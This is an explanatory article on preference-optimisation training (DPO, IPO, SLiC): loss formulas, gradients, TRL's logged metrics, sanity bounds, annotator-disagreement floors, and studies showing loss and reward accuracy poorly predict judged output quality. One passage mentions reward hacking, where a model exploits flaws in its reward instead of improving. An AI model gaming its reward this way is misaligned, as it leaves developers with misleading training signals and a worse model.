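# Training curves in preference optimisation: what loss, gradient norm, regression residual and held-out accuracy reveal

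## What a preference-optimisation run computes and logs

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses. An annotator (a person or, now often, another model) picks the better response, which is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green." In most real pairs the responses are closer in quality, such as two competent summaries of the same Reddit post.

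Every few training steps, the software logs numbers such as the loss, the size of the gradient and the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and developers plot them as curves. All of these numbers come from a few log-probabilities.

### From a reward model to a loss on pairs

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores any response, to the pairs. The language model then generates responses, and developers use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise their scores. To keep the model near its starting point, they add a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved.

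Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that PPO adds a reward network and a value network, each of which may be as large as the language model, and that developers typically keep all of them in memory. The model also has to generate text at every training step, which slows training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model by algebra. For any reward r and a given prompt x, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

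$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here y is a response and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\log Z\big]$$

The term Z is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, uses only this difference. Under this model, an annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref), called the model's implicit reward for a response, and trains the language model directly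 on the preference pairs.

Many developers switched to DPO after people spent some months working out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Lambert attributes the switch mostly to convenience, since DPO takes less compute and is easier to get working. He does not claim that the resulting models are better, and suggests that methods which train on newly generated output from the model itself may be able to reach better performance.

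### The log-ratio gap and the margin

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long responses have large negative totals. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability of the same response gives every response a starting value of zero, because the two models are normally identical at the first step. TRL uses the model's initial state as the reference unless the user supplies another. Since the reference never changes, the software can compute its log-probabilities once for the whole dataset and store them, which by Lambert's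 estimate halves peak memory.

Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. The log-ratio gap h is the rise in log-probability of the chosen response since the start, minus the same rise for the rejected response:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin is βh, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* gives an example with two pairs. In the first, the log-probability of the chosen response rises from −2.5 to −2.0 and that of the rejected response falls from −2.5 to −3.0, so h = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. In the second, the chosen response rises from −2.0 to −1.5 and the rejected response falls from −3.0 to −4.0, so h = 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. At β = 0.1 the margins are 0.1 and 0.15, and the logged value would be their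 average, 0.125.

### Three losses, three slopes

DPO minimises the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right)$$

At the first step, h = 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. For the two pairs above, the loss is 0.6327 at β = 0.1. Thinking Machines also computed it at β = 0.05 and β = 0.5 and got 0.6624 and 0.4305. The model, the pairs and the accuracy of 100% are the same in all three cases. A lower DPO loss therefore doesn't indicate a better model when two runs use different values of β.

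The hinge loss goes back to Zhao and colleagues, whose method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), predates DPO by a little. Their version has no reference model. It is max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)), with δ set to 1 in their experiments, plus a term that keeps the model close to ordinary supervised training. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) put reference-normalised log-probabilities into the same formula, and TRL's "hinge" option follows that version:

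$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\;1-\beta h)$$

It reaches zero once h reaches 1/β and stays there.

The squared loss treats the problem as regression:

$$L_{\text{sq}}=(h-\text{target})^2$$

The residual is h − target. In identity preference optimisation (IPO), all pairs have the same target, which depends only on β. In REBEL, each pair's target is proportional to the difference between the rewards of its two responses.

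Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO, SLiC and IPO each apply a convex function to the same quantity, βh, so the practical difference between them is the slope of that function. The table shows the upward push on h (the negative of the loss's slope) at β = 0.1. The squared loss is written as (βh − 1)², which puts the target at h = 10.

| h | DPO (logistic) | Hinge | Squared |
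|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0 | −0.8 |

The DPO loss keeps widening the gap h of a well-separated pair, but more and more weakly as h grows. The hinge loss has zero gradient on such a pair. The squared loss narrows the gap, so a pair at h = 50 gets a stronger correction than one the model ranks the wrong way round at h = −10. If a model can separate every pair in its training set, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite h, and training widens the gaps without limit. Tang and colleagues do not think this matters much in practice, because real preferences are almost never unanimous and disagreement between annotators keeps the gaps finite. Their argument is weaker for a dataset in which each prompt appears once, with one label, because a large model can then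 fit every label, including the mistaken ones.

The same β also has different effects under different losses because their slopes differ. Near h = 0, the logistic loss at a given β keeps the model close to the reference about as strongly as the squared loss at half that β. This comparison comes from expanding the losses around h = 0, which does not work for the hinge loss because it has a corner. In a summarisation experiment by Tang and colleagues, the squared loss did best at β around 1 and the logistic loss at β around 10.

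### The DPO gradient

The gradient of the DPO loss takes two applications of the chain rule. Write u = βh. The slope of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). The reference model has no trainable parameters, so only the trained model's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u. Together, for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta h)\;\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

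The bracket sets the direction of each update. The optimiser steps against the gradient, which moves the parameters towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the loss also falls when both responses become less likely, if the rejected response's probability falls faster.

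The factor σ(−βh) weights the pair by how wrong the model is about it. The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at +2 and below 0.01 at +5. Rafailov and colleagues trained without this weight and found that the model could degenerate.

β appears twice. Outside the sigmoid it scales the whole gradient, and inside it controls how soon a pair stops contributing. The weight drops to a tenth of its starting value at a margin of about 2.9, which means h = 29 at β = 0.1 but h = 6 at β = 0.5. A higher β gives larger gradients at the start of a run and an earlier fade.

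A run is saturated when most pairs have weights close to zero. In the forum question *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reported that the average implicit reward had reached +15 for chosen responses and −35 for rejected ones. These rewards are log-ratios times β, so the average margin is 50. A pair with that margin has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²², which is too small to affect training, though some pairs in the same batch may have much smaller margins and still affect it.

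### What the software logs

TRL records the following for a DPO run, along with bookkeeping such as the learning rate and the number of tokens so far.

| Name in the log | What it is | On held-out pairs too? |
|---|---|---|
| loss | average loss since the last log entry | yes |
| grad_norm | length of the gradient vector over all trained parameters, before clipping | no |
| rewards/chosen | average of β × log-ratio for chosen responses | yes |
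| rewards/rejected | the same for rejected responses | yes |
| rewards/margins | average margin, βh | yes |
| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs with a positive margin (reward accuracy) | yes |
| logps/chosen, logps/rejected | average log-probability under the trained model alone | yes |
| entropy | how spread out the model's next-token predictions are, averaged over tokens | yes |

In Hugging Face's list, the description of logps could mean an average over tokens or over whole responses. Values in the hundreds below zero must be sums over tokens. On a fixed set of pairs, a second check is that any change in rewards/chosen should equal β times the change in logps/chosen if the log-probabilities are summed.

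The gradient norm is available only for training batches, because evaluation runs forward passes without computing gradients. If the norm exceeds a maximum, 1.0 by default in TRL, the gradient is scaled down, or clipped. TRL logs the norm before clipping, so spikes still appear in the log even though the optimiser receives the clipped gradient.

By default, TRL processes 8 pairs per device at each step and writes a log entry every 10 steps, so on a single device each entry covers 80 pairs. An accuracy of 70% measured on 80 pairs has a standard error of about five points, so much of the jitter in these curves is sampling noise. During the first pass through the data, the training metrics come from pairs the model has not yet trained on, so they behave much like held-out metrics. TRL makes three passes by default, and from the second pass on the model has already trained on these pairs, so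 the metrics no longer behave like held-out ones.

The general training code beneath TRL runs no evaluation by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, so users need to switch evaluation on and supply a separate set of pairs to get held-out metrics. These appear as a second group of curves whose names begin with "eval_". Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes an option that also runs an evaluation before the first step. For DPO, this first evaluation helps check the set-up. Every margin should be zero, and the accuracy should be near zero too, apart from rounding noise, because TRL counts a pair as correct only when the chosen reward is strictly higher.

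The software computes all of these quantities by feeding the model the two responses from the dataset and reading off the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. The entropy also describes the model's predictions along those existing responses.

Win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's own output to a reference response. Rafailov and colleagues had their trained model summarise Reddit posts from a test set and asked GPT-4 to compare each summary with a human-written one. GPT-4 preferred the model's summary about 61% of the time. They also checked GPT-4's judgements against those of human raters. On a sample of comparisons involving the DPO model, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 67% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. Reward accuracy, by contrast, describes how the model's probabilities have shifted on existing pairs of responses,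 often written by other models. A model can score well on it and still write poorly, because the responses it now favours when it generates may not resemble either response in any pair.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model directly on human preference pairs whose summaries came from other models. The loss went down as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length, which no curve in the TRL list would have shown. They had to use a separate ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, and that checkpoint's summaries averaged 41 words, against 24 for the model before preference training.

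### Three faults

Over-optimisation is continued improvement on the training objective while the quality of generated responses falls. To produce it deliberately, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models for 20,000 steps under six losses, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement. They compared win rate with KL divergence from the starting model. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, in much the same pattern for every loss. TRL's list does not include this divergence, which one has to estimate on responses sampled from the trained model. The squared log-ratio on the dataset's own responses can approximate it while the model is near its starting point, but in their experiments the two no longer matched when β was small and the model had moved far from that point.

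Instability is a failure of the optimisation itself, in which individual updates become so large or erratic that the loss jumps. The run then either recovers slowly or ends in NaN (not-a-number) values. The usual symptom is a spike in the gradient norm. The loss curve is less reliable, because Hugging Face's training code by default replaces an infinite or NaN loss in the log with the average of recent valid losses. This replacement doesn't change how the gradients are computed, so a broken run can show a smooth loss curve for a while.

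A mis-scaled loss has a wrong constant factor somewhere, and the harm depends on where. A wrong factor multiplying the whole loss often does little harm. The squared losses (βh − 1)² and (h − 1/β)² have the same minimum, but at β = 0.1 the second is 100 times larger, so it starts at 100 instead of 1 and its gradients are 100 times larger. TRL's default optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels most of that factor, although gradient clipping may now act on every step. A wrong factor inside the loss does more harm. If the code averages log-probabilities over tokens but the target assumes sums, h and its target are in different units, and the model trains steadily towards an unintended gap.

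## A sample DPO log and the rules of thumb used to read it

WalkingLabs' *Training Metrics*, a page of the online course Hands-on Modern RL, shows a short log from a DPO exercise. The exercise uses β = 0.1 to train a half-billion-parameter chat model to be less sycophantic (less ready to agree with whatever the user believes). WalkingLabs offers the log as a teaching example of typical output, not as the record of a documented run.

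| Step | Reward accuracy | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | −0.0156 | −0.0468 | 0.0312 | 0.6821 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.0891 | −0.0356 | 0.1247 | 0.6543 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.2314 | −0.1107 | 0.3421 | 0.5987 |
| 45 | 0.92 | 0.9201 | −0.6431 | 1.5632 | 0.2103 |

At step 5 the loss is only 0.011 below 0.693, its value before training. Both rewards are slightly negative, so the chosen and rejected responses have both become a little less probable than under the reference model, the rejected ones more so. The accuracy of 0.52 is close to chance. At step 10 the accuracy is 0.58, but five steps at TRL's default batch size cover only 40 pairs, which gives a standard error of about eight points. The accuracy of 0.72 at step 15 is the first clear sign of learning.

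At step 45 the chosen reward is 0.92. Dividing by β gives a log-ratio of 9.2, so a typical chosen response is now about 10,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and a typical rejected one is about 600 times less probable. The change per token is small. In a 200-token chosen response, each token is about 5% more probable on average. A pair with the average margin of 1.56 still has about a third of its starting gradient weight, so the run is not saturated.

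### Rules from arithmetic and rules from experience

WalkingLabs says a healthy loss starts near 0.69, falls, and levels off above zero. Margin and accuracy should rise together, with accuracy ending between 0.8 and 0.95. Von Csefalvay (2025) writes in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a series of blog posts for engineers, that accuracy should approach 1.0. He reads an early plateau in the margin as a sign that the learning rate is too low or that the model has nothing left to learn from the dataset, and he thinks people overestimate how much signal a preference dataset contains.

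Some of these rules follow from the formula for the loss. Others are claims from experience, which may be good advice but have exceptions.

| Rule | Basis | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| The loss starts at 0.693 | arithmetic | the reference differs from the starting model, or the loss has extra terms |
| The loss levels off above zero | arithmetic, on pairs not yet used for training | labels on which nobody would disagree |
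| A loss stuck at 0.69 means a low learning rate or bad data | experience | a very small β |
| A quick fall to zero means memorisation | experience | easy pairs |
| A spike means a high learning rate or uneven batches | experience | a few mislabelled pairs in a small batch |
| Accuracy and margin rise together | experience | a few pairs with very large margins |
| The chosen reward rises and the rejected reward falls | experience | both fall |

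The last exception is common. Hugging Face's TRL documentation states that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely. The rules don't cover the quality of the model's responses, which loss and accuracy tracked poorly in several published runs.

A flat loss is harder to interpret than the rule suggests. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the loss depends on β and the log-ratio gap h only through their product, so at a small β it can stay nearly flat while the model moves a long way. Suppose training has opened an average gap of 10, with little variation between pairs. At β = 0.1 the loss is about 0.31, well below its starting value of 0.693. At β = 0.01 it is 0.64, and at β = 0.001 it is 0.688, which looks as if the model has learned nothing. The paper proposes a recentred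 and rescaled loss that follows h itself. With an ordinary log, a simpler check is to divide the margin by β.

Early in a run, a larger β would normally make the logged margin grow faster, because the margin is β times h. In the worked example from Thinking Machines, identical log-probabilities give a margin of 0.0625 at β = 0.05 and 0.625 at β = 0.5. WalkingLabs instead expects margins to grow slowly, or hardly at all, when β is large, because a large β holds the model close to its reference. That is a reasonable expectation for h, which is the margin divided by β.

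Rules for spikes mostly come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For that setting, von Csefalvay suggests investigating when the highest recent loss is more than twice the earlier average. The DPO loss is much noisier, because it has one value per pair, whereas a supervised loss averages over every token in a batch. For example, a model that separates every pair by a margin of 3, but has one pair in ten the wrong way round, has an average loss of 0.35. With eight pairs per batch, about one batch in five contains two or more wrong pairs, and two are enough to push the loss to 0.80, more than twice the average. In a log that records every batch, this rule would constantly raise false alarms.

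### The starting value

The plain DPO loss starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 regardless of the data, learning rate or β. An evaluation before the first update should give this number almost exactly, and the first training entry should be close to it. If either value is off, the cause is probably in the set-up or the logging.

If the loss doesn't start near 0.693, the reference may be wrong. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, warns that stored reference log-probabilities become invalid if training starts from a different model. The gaps between the policy and reference log-probabilities are then non-zero before training begins, and the loss usually starts above 0.693. A combined objective can also change the starting value. In an example from Hugging Face, TRL weights the DPO loss by 0.8 and adds two other losses, one of them the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses. Most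 of the starting loss may then come from the supervised term.

The software can also log the wrong loss. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user found that version 4.46.1 of the training library multiplied the loss by the number of gradient accumulation steps (the small batches whose gradients the software adds up before each update). With eight steps, the loss in a DPO run would start at 5.55 instead of 0.69. Installing the development version fixed the problem.

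Averaging log-probabilities over tokens does not change the starting loss, because the initial margin is still zero. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation for the Allen Institute for AI's trainer, lists a length-normalised loss of this kind as the default. Its runs should also start at 0.693, but their later margins can't be compared directly with those of a run that sums over tokens.

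*Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much stranger curve, with a loss of 4.95 at step 500, 33.7 at step 4,500 and 0.015 by step 30,500. The paper calls the first value relatively high. It is seven times the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so either the logged number carries an extra factor or the first 500 steps made the model badly wrong about the preferences. A constant factor could account for the 4.95, but not for the later jump to nearly seven times that. The paper suggests a learning-rate anomaly, a problem in the data or a momentary hardware fault. The margins at the spike would have narrowed this down, because a correctly scaled loss of 33.7 requires at least one pair with a margin of about −34 or lower.

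### Loss against margin

Loss and margin come from the same pairs, so each limits the other. The DPO loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is never lower than the function at the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence

$$\text{mean loss}\;\ge\;-\log\sigma(\text{mean margin})=\log\left(1+e^{-\text{mean margin}}\right)$$

For two pairs with margins 0 and 2, the losses are 0.693 and 0.127, and their mean is 0.410. The loss at the mean margin of 1 is 0.313. The mean loss equals the loss at the mean margin only when all pairs have the same margin, and the difference grows as the margins spread out.

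For the teaching log, the lower bounds are 0.678, 0.633, 0.537 and 0.190. The logged losses are 0.6821, 0.6543, 0.5987 and 0.2103, so every loss is above its bound.

Given its accuracy, the last row passes only narrowly. At step 45, 8% of the pairs have a margin of zero or less, each with a loss of at least 0.693. If their margins are exactly zero, the other 92% must average 1.70, and the lowest possible mean loss is 0.2099. To get the logged 0.2103, nearly all the wrongly ranked pairs would need margins close to zero and nearly all the others would need margins close to 1.7. Real preference data would hardly ever produce this, so the row is probably invented.

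A hobbyist's model card, FriendliAI's *SmolLM 135M neuraltxt dpo v1*, has more believable numbers. This much smaller model, also trained at β = 0.1, had an average margin of 1.65, an accuracy of 0.72 and a loss of 0.457 on held-out pairs. The margin is slightly higher than in the teaching log, yet the loss is more than twice as high and the accuracy is 20 points lower. The loss is also well above its lower bound of 0.176 for this average margin, so the margins must vary widely, with some large positive ones raising the average. von Csefalvay writes that a larger margin means higher accuracy and that accuracy tracks the sigmoid of the margin, which would predict 0.84 here instead of the reported 0.72.

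A loss below the bound means that the software has logged loss and margin on different scales or averaged them over different pairs. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's training service, included a sample log with this problem. At step 50 the loss is 0.6838 and the margin is 0.002147, which gives a bound of 0.6921. The chosen and rejected rewards in the same log are 0.053621 and 0.032152. They differ by 0.021469, ten times the logged margin. Since β was 0.1, the code had apparently multiplied the margin by β twice. The corrected margin gives a bound of 0.6825, and the loss is above it. The error affected the display, not the training. Thinking Machines has since removed the sample log from the guide, and the worked example in its tutorial scales the margin correctly.

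The check catches only a loss that is below the bound, so it misses errors that lower the bound or raise the loss. If the software omits β and logs h as the margin, the logged margin is ten times too large at β = 0.1. This lowers the bound, so a run that is learning still passes. A loss multiplied by the number of accumulation steps also passes, although its starting value reveals the error.

The bound also assumes the plain DPO loss. TRL's "robust" option corrects for an assumed rate ε of flipped labels, which amounts to subtracting ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin from the loss. The corrected loss still starts at 0.693, but it can fall below the bound, and even below zero, when nothing is wrong with the run.

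### The noise floor

Annotators disagree, so even a perfect model of their preferences has a positive expected loss. Suppose that a share p of annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that the model gives A a probability q of winning, where q is the sigmoid of the margin. The expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p:

$$L_{\min}=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

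If annotators agree with the majority 75% of the time on every pair, p is 0.75 and the loss floor is 0.562. The model reaches this floor when its margin in favour of the majority's choice is log 3, or about 1.1, whatever the value of β. The 0.562 figure applies only to the logistic loss, since the squared loss has a different floor that depends on β.

However, "75% agreement" often means that two annotators pick the same response on 75% of pairs. The probability p that a single label matches the majority is then higher than 75%, because two annotators disagree whenever just one of them departs from the majority. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the probability that two independent annotators disagree on a pair as (1 − μ²)/2, where μ = 2p − 1. Setting this to 0.25 gives p = 0.854, which lowers the floor to 0.416.

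That still assumes all pairs are equally contentious. If annotators were unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, two of them would again agree 75% of the time, but the floor would be 0.347. So the floor for 75% agreement between two annotators is between 0.347 and 0.416. Rafailov and colleagues' human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time, which puts the floor between about 0.49 and 0.53.

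Disagreement between annotators also limits held-out accuracy. If two annotators agree on 75% of pairs, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match between 75% and 85% of the labels. Held-out accuracy therefore can't reach the target of 1.0 unless the labels are close to unanimous.

If the training loss falls below the floor, when it does so matters as much as how far it falls. From the second pass through the data onwards, the most likely explanation is that the model has memorised labels. During the first pass, a low loss instead suggests that the dataset contains duplicates or that the pairs are easier than the assumed agreement rate implies. A single log entry is weak evidence in either case, because the loss varies widely between pairs. With p = 0.75 and the best possible margin, each pair has a loss of either 0.288 or 1.386, so an average over 80 pairs has a standard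 error of about 0.05.

Many current datasets contain easy pairs by design. Lambert describes the data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected ones. The label depends only on which model wrote the response, so there are no annotators to disagree, and the loss floor depends on how easily one can tell the two models' writing apart. That floor is probably close to zero, so a very low loss on such data is not evidence of memorisation.

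The teaching log's final loss of 0.21 would be at the floor if the labels were about 95% reliable, which is plausible for pairs in which one response plainly flatters the user. The loss of 0.015 in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* would be at the floor if the labels were 99.8% reliable. The paper interprets its low values as a sign of effective learning, helped by easier batches and regularisation. Memorisation would produce the same curve, but measuring the loss on held-out pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

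### The ceiling on implicit reward

The trained model's log-probability for a response cannot be higher than zero, so the implicit reward has an upper limit:

$$r(y)\;\le\;-\beta\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The 200-token response in the earlier example has a log-probability of −139 under the reference model, so at β = 0.1 its reward cannot exceed 13.9. It would reach 13.9 only if the model produced this exact response to the prompt every time.

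The forum user whose chosen reward climbed to +15, in the thread *DPO*, did not give β. At TRL's default of 0.1, the reference model's average log-probability for the chosen responses must have been −150 or lower, which is ordinary for answers of a few hundred tokens. The first logged value of logps/chosen is close to that average, because the trained model has barely moved from the reference at that point. If it was −300, the reward's ceiling is 30, and training has removed half of the initial log-probability deficit, which would be a lot for responses the model is not meant to memorise. If it was −100, a reward of +15 is impossible, and the log must contain an error such as a different β, an outdated reference cache or a mix of summed and averaged log-probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens lowers the ceiling to β times the average negative log-probability per token, or 0.069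 in the 200-token example.

Rejected responses have no corresponding limit, because their log-probability can fall indefinitely. The same user's rejected reward of −35 means their log-probability fell by 350 on average at β = 0.1. Von Csefalvay warns that chosen rewards that keep climbing without limit likely indicate reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward instead of improving. But in DPO the chosen reward has to level off eventually, so a margin that keeps growing after that must come from rejected responses becoming less probable.

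## Loss and accuracy against judged quality in DPO, IPO and SLiC runs

Loss and reward accuracy are useful guides to a run only if they correlate with the quality of the model's own responses. Testing this requires measuring both the training metrics and the judged quality of many trained models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained 63 models, one for each combination of three model sizes, three losses and seven values of β.

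The models were from Pythia, a family of open research models, and had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Each model first learned to summarise Reddit posts from examples, then trained for one pass on about 92,000 preference pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. The losses were DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss in the form (βh − 1)², and SLiC's hinge loss with a reference model.

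Each model summarised 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, in random order so that position favoured neither. The researchers measured loss, accuracy and KL divergence on the same held-out set. They also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints per run. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points, so small differences between two checkpoints mean little.

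### How the win rate changed

Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. A small β let the model move far from the reference, past the point where the win rate peaked. The 1B models reached the highest divergences and began to worsen almost immediately, while the 6.9B models deteriorated less.

IPO appeared less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses, and its 6.9B models showed little or none. This may be partly because the squared loss restrains the model more strongly than the logistic loss at the same β. IPO would therefore end at lower divergences even if its curve had the same shape, and some of its runs may have stopped before the peak.

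In the runs with a weak constraint, most 6.9B models did best within the first 25% of the epoch and then declined, and the smaller models tended to do the same. A quarter of an epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps at the batch size of 128. Learning-rate warmup took the first 150 steps, so the best checkpoint came very soon after warmup ended. With so few checkpoints per run, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

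Repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline, because each model saw each pair only once. When β was small, one epoch was several times too much training in these runs, though developers often treat it as safe because no pair is repeated.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B, trained on dialogue data. Other groups have since seen it in newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the Reddit summaries and used a reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell as the divergence grew.

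Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ran DPO for four epochs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also at β = 0.01 and on the same kind of data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model on 512 posts. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, so it was judged slightly better than the starting model after the first epoch and worse at both later checkpoints. They judged no checkpoint before the end of the first epoch, so the win rate may have peaked higher before then.

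### Loss and accuracy within one model size

Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate of each checkpoint's summaries against its loss and against its reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs it ranked correctly. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between win rate and either measure.

Across the IPO runs, accuracy had a weak positive correlation with win rate, but the correlation disappeared within each model size. Larger models fit the preference data better and also write better summaries, so pooling the sizes produces a correlation even if accuracy has no connection to quality among models of one size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 1B models have accuracies of 58% to 62% and win rates around 30%, the 2.8B models 62% to 66% and around 45%, and the 6.9B models 66% to 70% and around 55%, with no correlation within each size. The pooled points would slope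 upwards, but accuracy would not help a developer choose among the 6.9B checkpoints.

Like that developer, people usually use a training curve to choose a checkpoint, a learning rate or a value of β for a model they have already picked. They rarely use it to find out whether a 7-billion-parameter model writes better than a 1-billion-parameter one.

There are two reasons for caution about the missing correlation. First, an accuracy of 65% on 256 pairs also has a standard error of three points, so noise alone could hide a modest relationship if the models of one size differed by only a few points. Second, the scale of the loss changes with β, so a plot that pools seven values of β could show a weaker relationship than exists at any single one. Accuracy doesn't have this second problem, but it predicted the win rate no better than the loss did.

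A more recent experiment suggests that the result isn't limited to old, small models. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers DPO runs on several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. For each size, the researchers picked the configuration with the lowest validation loss and measured where its score fell between those of the best configuration (a regret of 0) and the worst (a regret of 1). The average regret was 0.50 on static capability tests, 0.62 on chat quality and 0.53 on the two combined. If the scores were spread evenly between best and worst, choosing at random would give an expected regret of 0.5. Choosing by lowest loss was therefore about as good as choosing at random, and perhaps worse for chat quality.

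Rafailov and colleagues contrast their result with pre-training and instruction tuning, where a lower loss usually means a better model. The difference is one of degree, because validation loss and the quality of generated text can also diverge during supervised fine-tuning. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several earlier papers in which researchers found this divergence and chose checkpoints by reward model or by generated samples instead.

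### The curve of win rate against KL divergence

A formula for the rise and fall comes from older work on reward models. To measure over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's score under a proxy, and tracked its score under the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell.

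The formula that best described the gold score was

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants α and β′ are fitted to data, and β′ is unrelated to the β in the preference loss. Taking the square root makes d behave more like a distance, because for small changes to the model, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

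Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta'-\beta'\log d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta'-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta' d^*$$

With illustrative values of α = 0.30 and β′ = 0.12, α/β′ is 2.5 and the peak is at d* = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, where the KL divergence is 4.48² ≈ 20 and the win rate is 0.12 × 4.48 ≈ 0.54. The curve gives a win rate of 0.46 at half that distance (a divergence of 5) and 0.33 at twice the distance (a divergence of 80). For any α and β′, the curve retains 85% of its peak value at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance.

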